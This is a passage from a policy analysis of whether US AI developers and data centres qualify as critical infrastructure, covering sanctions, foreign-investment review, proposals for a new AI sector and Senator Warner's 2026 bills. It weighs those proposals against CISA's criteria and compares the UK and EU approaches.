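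A developer's sector rarely matters to anything other than incident reporting, but it can matter to sanctions, which can reach people whom prosecutors can't. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13694 of 2015, the Treasury can freeze the American property of people involved in serious cyberattacks from abroad. One ground is harm to services provided by companies "in a critical infrastructure sector", which the order defines using the list of sectors in PPD-21. If a foreign group disabled ChatGPT, the Treasury could use this ground only if OpenAI was in one of those sectors. It could punish the theft of model weights under a separate ground for stealing trade secrets, which doesn't depend on the victim's sector.

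### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Its powers come from a section of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some of the act's provisions don't expire, and this section is one of them, so reviews would continue if the rest of the act lapsed.

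The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business, so it could review a foreign takeover of Anthropic without deciding whether Anthropic owned critical infrastructure. Classification matters more when a foreign investor buys a smaller stake that comes with a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can review such an investment only if the business deals in critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

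For this purpose, Treasury regulations list specific types of infrastructure (31 C.F.R. part 800, appendix A). The list includes internet exchange points that let networks connect publicly, some large internet networks, and data centres at the landing points of undersea cables. It doesn't include AI models or data centres in general. xAI's site in Memphis is hundreds of miles from the sea, so it isn't at a cable landing point, and training frontier models doesn't put it on the list.

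The committee may still be able to review smaller foreign investments in a developer for other reasons. The developer might hold export-controlled technology, or keep sensitive data about more than a million people, perhaps because users discuss their health with its chatbot. If the committee finds a risk, it can demand conditions, such as keeping the foreign investor away from the company's technical secrets, and the president can block the deal. These powers depend on foreign investment, so the committee can't use them to supervise a developer that has no foreign investors.

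### The consequences compared

| Consequence | Legal source | What triggers it | Does it require being in a sector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of information given to CISA | 6 U.S.C. 671–674 | Voluntary submission about critical infrastructure or a protected system | No, it uses the statutory definition and adds protected systems |
| Protection for sharing threat information | 6 U.S.C. 1501–1510 | Sharing threat indicators or defensive measures under the act's rules | No, it covers private entities in general |
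| Faster security clearances | Executive Order 13636 | Working for an owner or operator of critical infrastructure | No, it uses the statutory definition |
| Free CISA services | 6 U.S.C. 659 | A request that CISA chooses to accept | No |
| Seat on an ANCHOR-CI council | 6 U.S.C. 451 and the notice of July 2026 | Approval by CISA's director | Not for every council, and a seat doesn't create membership |
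| Priority contracts, loans and demands for information | Defense Production Act | A need related to national defence | No, it has its own definition |
| Longer sentences for attackers | Sentencing guideline 2B1.1 | Conviction for a computer crime involving critical infrastructure | No, it has its own definition |
| Sanctions on foreign attackers | Executive Order 13694 | A serious cyberattack from abroad | Yes, for the ground based on harm to a sector |
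| Review of smaller foreign investments | 50 U.S.C. 4565 | Foreign investment with certain rights in a sensitive business | No, it has its own list |

### What classification does not bring

If the government agreed that OpenAI's models and data centres were critical infrastructure in every sense, OpenAI still wouldn't need a licence to train or sell a model. It wouldn't have to test a model before releasing it or meet any security standard for its weights. The government would have no new power to inspect its models or halt a training run.

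The definition of critical infrastructure identifies what the country needs to protect, but it doesn't authorise any federal agency to give the owner orders. Congress has to grant that power separately by law, as it did when it let CISA issue subpoenas to companies that fail to report cyber incidents.

The chemical industry shows that classification as critical infrastructure is separate from the power to enforce security standards. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security enforced security standards at high-risk chemical plants under a law that Congress had passed for that purpose. When the law expired in July 2023, the department could no longer enforce the standards, although chemicals remained one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors throughout.

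The water industry had a similar experience in the same year. The Environmental Protection Agency, the lead federal agency for the sector, told states to check the cybersecurity of public water systems during their regular inspections. All sides accepted that drinking water was critical infrastructure, but several states and two water associations sued, arguing that the agency lacked the authority to give this instruction. The agency withdrew it in October 2023.

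Other sectors have binding rules, but these come from sector-specific laws. A nuclear plant needs a licence because of the Atomic Energy Act, and large power companies must follow cybersecurity standards because of the Federal Power Act. If Congress wanted similar rules for frontier models, it would have to decide which agency should write them and what they should cover, because adding AI to the list of sectors would not settle either question.

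The government can also get some information or influence without infrastructure status. It can write security requirements into its contracts with developers, or try to use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. The president's authority under that act to redirect scarce goods and services might be the closest existing thing to a power to halt training. In an emergency, a president might try to take processors away from a training run and give them to the military. That would be an unusual use of the act, and it wouldn't depend on whether the run or the data centre was critical infrastructure.

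President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models creates a separate category, the "covered frontier model", instead of using the existing infrastructure classifications. Because this category covers the models themselves, it comes closer to the questions about testing and access that infrastructure policy leaves out. But the accompanying scheme is voluntary, so a developer with a covered frontier model could decline to take part. Being in the category also wouldn't make the model critical infrastructure.

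## Why do some want a separate sector for AI or data centres?

People who want a separate sector argue that the country increasingly depends on AI and data centres, and that no federal agency is clearly responsible for protecting them. They have good evidence for the growing dependence, but their claim about responsibility is weaker because CISA already leads the Information Technology Sector, which probably includes the AI developers and most cloud companies. Two American groups published proposals in 2026, but President Trump doesn't appear to have acted on either by early December.

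### The two proposals

On 20 August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a proposal for an AI sector made up of companies, sites and technologies whose "primary purpose" is building or running AI systems. The sector would include models, data centres, the companies that design and make AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers.

The American Security Project, a think tank, had proposed a narrower sector in June, for AI data centres only. It would include only the largest sites, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. That threshold comes from Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up building permits.

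| | ARI | American Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| What the sector would contain | Models, data centres, chips and delivery platforms | Large AI data centres |
| Would it include a developer that rents all its computing power? | Yes | Probably not |
| Preferred lead agency | CISA | CISA |
| How the president would create it | A national security memorandum | An amendment to NSM-22, or a replacement for it |
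| What the group thinks is missing | Coordination with industry, information sharing, a map of important assets, and protection standards | An agency that studies new risks, works with the industry and leads the response to attacks |

ARI also wants the lead agency to identify systemically important AI companies, and wants intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with the industry. The American Security Project complains that no federal rule requires background checks for staff with access to AI data centres, and attributes this to the lack of a sector. That explanation is doubtful, because putting a company in a sector doesn't by itself require it to run background checks.

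### The four tests

The best available standard for judging these proposals comes from a report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden. Congress had asked for it in section 9002(b) of the defence authorisation act for 2021, which told the Secretary to review the list of sectors and recommend changes. CISA prepared the report and set out five questions to ask about a possible new sector. ARI combines the first two, which leaves four tests:

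1. **A coherent sector.** Is it a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society?
2. **Debilitating disruption.** Could disrupting it do debilitating harm to security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
3. **A gap in governance.** Does it face risks that existing mechanisms, policies or governance structures don't fully address?
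4. **A benefit from coordination.** Do its main participants need to maintain a partnership beyond the arrangements they already have?

In his November 2022 *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership*, Biden wrote that he had found no "critical concerns" with the department's findings or recommendations. But the tests are guidance, so a president could add a sector that failed them or refuse one that passed. CISA said the process "may yield multiple alternatives" rather than a simple yes or no.

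The government could instead make AI a subsector of Information Technology, though neither group proposes this. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security made election infrastructure a subsector of Government Facilities, which gave election officials their own place in the system without adding a sector.

### Is AI a coherent sector?

The companies in ARI's proposed sector share the function of producing AI services, and they depend closely on each other. For example, a model can't run without chips.

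The sector's limits are harder to define. A factory that makes AI chips might also make chips for phones, and a cloud data centre might train a model one week and process payrolls the next. The phrase "primary purpose" clearly covers OpenAI, but it may not cover a cloud company that earns most of its money from ordinary hosting. ARI wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out which organisations belong, based on risk, so the president might create the sector before its members were known.

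ARI would also include parts of other sectors in the AI sector, such as on-site power plants at AI data centres. An on-site gas plant might then belong to both the Energy Sector and the AI sector, each with its own lead agency. A seventeenth sector would create more of the overlapping boundaries that Mondaq warned about.

The American Security Project's sector would be easier to define, because officials can measure how much electricity a building needs. But it would leave out much of what worries ARI, including tampering with a model before it reaches the data centre.

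AI would probably still pass this test. CISA asks only for a "logical collection", and the existing sectors have vague and overlapping boundaries too.

### Would disrupting it be debilitating?

Both groups rely heavily on figures about how widely people use AI. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where a system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

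The count of high-impact uses is better evidence than the survey, because an employee who uses a chatbot every day may be able to work well without it. But the count doesn't show how many of these systems use frontier models, or what an agency would do if one failed.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. ARI reports that federal contracts related to AI grew by almost 150 percent in the year to August 2023, to $675 million, but that was less than a thousandth of annual federal contract spending. In a footnote, ARI cites a 2025 study in which 60 percent of surveyed organisations had evaluated AI tools built for businesses, but only 5 percent had put them into production. Adoption has probably grown a good deal since, but the study shows that far more organisations can be interested in AI than depend on it.

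CISA asks about disruption to a whole sector, which helps the proponents' case. A hospital that lost one model might switch to another, but it couldn't if they all failed together. ARI thinks this is a real danger because a handful of companies build the models everyone else uses and train them on much of the same data. A flaw could therefore appear in many products at once. Still, a shared flaw wouldn't necessarily make every model stop working, and ARI doesn't give an example of one that did.

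Data centres could also cause harm even if nobody depended on AI. If several large ones disconnected from the grid at once, the drop in demand could destabilise a region's power supply. The American Security Project reports that data centres began disconnecting unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids after September 2025. This is good evidence that they can endanger other infrastructure, but the obvious remedy is better rules for connecting to the grid, which energy regulators already have the power to write.

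Large data centres as a group would probably pass this test today, especially since many also run ordinary cloud services. It is less clear whether frontier models would. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes AI as "rapidly becoming integral" to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure. "Becoming" seems right, since there is still little public evidence about what hospitals, banks or utilities would do without AI.

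### Is there a gap in existing governance?

Whether AI needs its own sector depends mostly on this test. ARI argues that no existing authority governs AI's risks on the scale that the country's dependence on AI requires. The American Security Project goes further, claiming that no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres, coordinating with the industry or leading the response to an attack.

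That stronger claim is wrong if the Information Technology Sector already includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies. CISA leads that sector, and the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* (2021) requires lead agencies to provide specialised expertise to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in their sectors. Both groups want CISA to lead the new sector too, so it would include many companies CISA is already responsible for.

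Proponents could reply that having a lead agency doesn't mean the agency is dealing with the problem. CISA's test is whether existing arrangements *fully* address the risks, and there is good reason to think they don't. The Information Technology Sector's 2016 plan covers neither the theft of model weights nor the poisoning of training data.

That reply is persuasive, but it supports updating the plan at least as much as creating a sector. CISA could write a new plan with a chapter on frontier models, invite the developers onto the council and assign staff to work with them. This would be quicker than persuading a president to add a sector. If CISA tried this and AI took up too much of the council's time, or the council's other members had little to contribute, the case for a separate sector would be much stronger.

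Designation would also leave several of the gaps identified in the American Security Project's report. The report describes NSM-22 as giving each lead agency the authority to set minimum security requirements, and contrasts data centres with the power grid, which has mandatory standards. But designating a sector does not give an agency the authority to impose such standards on private companies, which has to come from Congress.

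If CISA's lawyers adopted the narrow reading of the Information Technology Sector, a company that only sells chatbots would fall outside it. Some frontier developers would then have no lead agency, and AI would easily pass this test.

### Would the industry benefit from more coordination?

AI developers would almost certainly benefit from working more closely with the government. ARI points out that a company's own security "stops at the firm's perimeter", while the attackers may be foreign intelligence services. An AI developer can't find out by itself what US intelligence agencies know about a plan to steal its model. It also can't protect the substations and fibre cables that its data centres need.

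The White House seems to accept at least part of this argument. In April 2026 its science office told federal agencies to share information with private companies about foreign campaigns to copy American models through distillation. This supports ARI's view that coordination is useful, but it also suggests that the government can coordinate without a new sector.

CISA asks whether the participants need more than the arrangements they already have. AI companies have several, including the special interest groups at IT-ISAC and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Trump administration also plans an AI-ISAC. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA quickly call meetings about emerging threats. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, thought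 it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the system it replaced.

It would therefore make sense to see how ANCHOR-CI and the AI-ISAC perform first. The argument against waiting is that attackers won't hold off in the meantime, and ARI thinks the country's dependence on AI is growing faster than its protection.

### Space and the bioeconomy

Two other industries have been considered as new sectors, but neither became one. In a 2021 report, the Department of Homeland Security recommended evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses biology to make products such as medicines and fuels (Nextgov, *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2022). Biden kept the list at sixteen sectors when he issued NSM-22 in 2024.

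Supporters of a space sector made much the same arguments that ARI now makes for AI. They said that space systems were technically unusual, that other sectors depended on them, and that adversaries had already attacked and spied on them.

Officials said a separate sector for space didn't make sense because space was already part of so "many different sectors", according to remarks that ARI quotes from WIRED. They also said that risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

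ARI argues that AI differs from both. It says space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, while no comparable authority governs AI. It also says AI faces unusual threats, including poisoned training data, stolen weights, distillation and flaws that spread from one model to many products.

The comparison with space is weaker than ARI suggests. The officials' stated objection was that space was spread across many sectors, and so is AI. Much of ARI's own report describes how government agencies, the armed forces, banks and power companies have built AI into their work. The better evidence for a dangerous dependence on AI also makes the officials' objection apply more strongly to AI.

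ARI could answer that its sector would contain the companies that produce AI, not everyone who uses it. The distinction is fair, but supporters of a space sector could have drawn it too, since relatively few companies build and operate satellites.

AI has a better case for its own sector than the bioeconomy does. Poisoning a model's training data is unlike most older cyberattacks, and a developer may not be able to find the damage by inspecting the model. The other threats are more familiar. Stealing weights resembles stealing any valuable trade secret, and the world already depends on a few operating systems and cloud companies. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals, but the government didn't create a sector for security software afterwards.

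The precedents don't bind Trump, and presidents and secretaries have often changed the sectors. The Department of Homeland Security counted at least twelve changes to the sectors or their subsectors between 1996 and 2017. But the last wholly new sector, Critical Manufacturing, was added in 2008, and in 2013 President Obama reduced the number of sectors by merging two into others.

### Objections to adding a sector

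Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead on AI security. He had worked on the attempt to create a space sector and recalled how hard it was to get every agency to agree on a lead. Agreement could be even harder for AI because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump, according to CyberScoop.

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice to lead because it already leads eight sectors and is used to problems that span industries. She may be right, but Commerce and Treasury would still have to accept that choice. If AI stayed in the Information Technology Sector, nobody would need to reopen the question of who leads.

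Kolasky doubts that adding a sector would accomplish much by itself. He told CyberScoop that the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". If officials told a new AI sector to work like the others, it would be unclear which one to copy.

His complaint has official support. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security found that lead agencies needed more consistent resources and clearer guidance, and that the department had no uniform way to measure whether a sector's partnership was working.

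A lead agency needs staff who understand the industry, but creating a sector doesn't provide the money to hire them. HSToday reports that officials at lead agencies described two difficulties to the Government Accountability Office: companies' participation is voluntary, and the agencies had few or no dedicated resources. In 2023, CSC 2.0, the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, judged the organisation, funding and focus of these agencies "inadequate". It had campaigned for a space sector, so it didn't object to new sectors in general.

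The problem would be worse for an agency that already has too much to do. The Department of Homeland Security leads or jointly leads ten of the sixteen sectors, and CISA has had deep budget cuts. An eleventh would probably take staff from the other ten unless Congress provided more money. The American Security Project seems to recognise this, since it proposes more funding and staff for CISA along with the new sector.

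A separate sector might have some effect even without new money, because officials use the sectors to decide who gets limited help. AI companies might be given higher priority, but that would lower another industry's priority.

Some people in industry worry that designation would bring too many rules. In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the data security company Rubrik supported designating AI but didn't want the designation to become a "regulatory hammer". Designation alone, however, doesn't give an agency new power to regulate.

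### Senator Warner's bills

The government would generally need a statute to impose new security duties on AI developers. ARI recognises this, since it separately asks Congress to have CISA develop enforceable standards for AI infrastructure.

Two bills that Senator Mark Warner announced on 21 July 2026 show what such duties might look like. They are part of a larger AI package, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes in detail.

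The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA could test the model and offer guidance, but it couldn't block the release or make the developer fix anything. A developer that still refused access seven days after a warning could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available.

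Under Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, developers can choose whether to give the government access, for up to 30 days before release.

Warner's bill would cover models based on their capabilities rather than on the critical infrastructure classifications. A model would be covered if it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The statutory definition of critical infrastructure protects nearly the same interests, but it is based on the harm the country would suffer from losing a system, not the harm the system could cause. A new model with no customers could therefore fall under the bill on the day its developer finished training it, even though its loss would harm nobody.

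The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would apply to data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they ran AI. Their owners would have to report their water and electricity use, backup power and other details to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the information every year. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day. The bill would also deny a tax break to AI data centres that didn't meet a green-building standard.

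That bill could conflict with the aims of people who want to protect data centres as critical infrastructure. It would require details including how much backup power a site has and how much fuel it stores, which would help someone plan an attack. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act wouldn't help owners keep these details secret, because it protects only information that companies provide voluntarily.

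King & Spalding wrote in late July that the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Neither appears to have become law by early December. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Warner could reintroduce them.

### Britain and the European Union

Other governments have also needed legislation to attach duties to data centres. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which promised operators more government support but gave them no new legal duties. As introduced in November 2025, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require most data centres of at least one megawatt to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The European Union listed data centres and set their duties in the same law, the NIS2 directive of 2022. It requires member states to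 make medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies manage cyber risks and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a separate category, so it would cover a developer only if the developer fitted a listed category, such as cloud computing.

### No American decision by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have created a sector for AI or data centres, or formally refused to. A secret designation is unlikely, because the law that required the 2021 report also requires the government to publish new sectors in the Federal Register. Congress has discussed data centres but hasn't designated them. Remarks by CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, suggest that the agency would rather protect particular systems than add whole industries.

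The same law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors at least every five years. The 2021 report was dated 12 November, so another review was due around the time supporters of an AI sector were making their case. There is no public sign that the Secretary has finished it.
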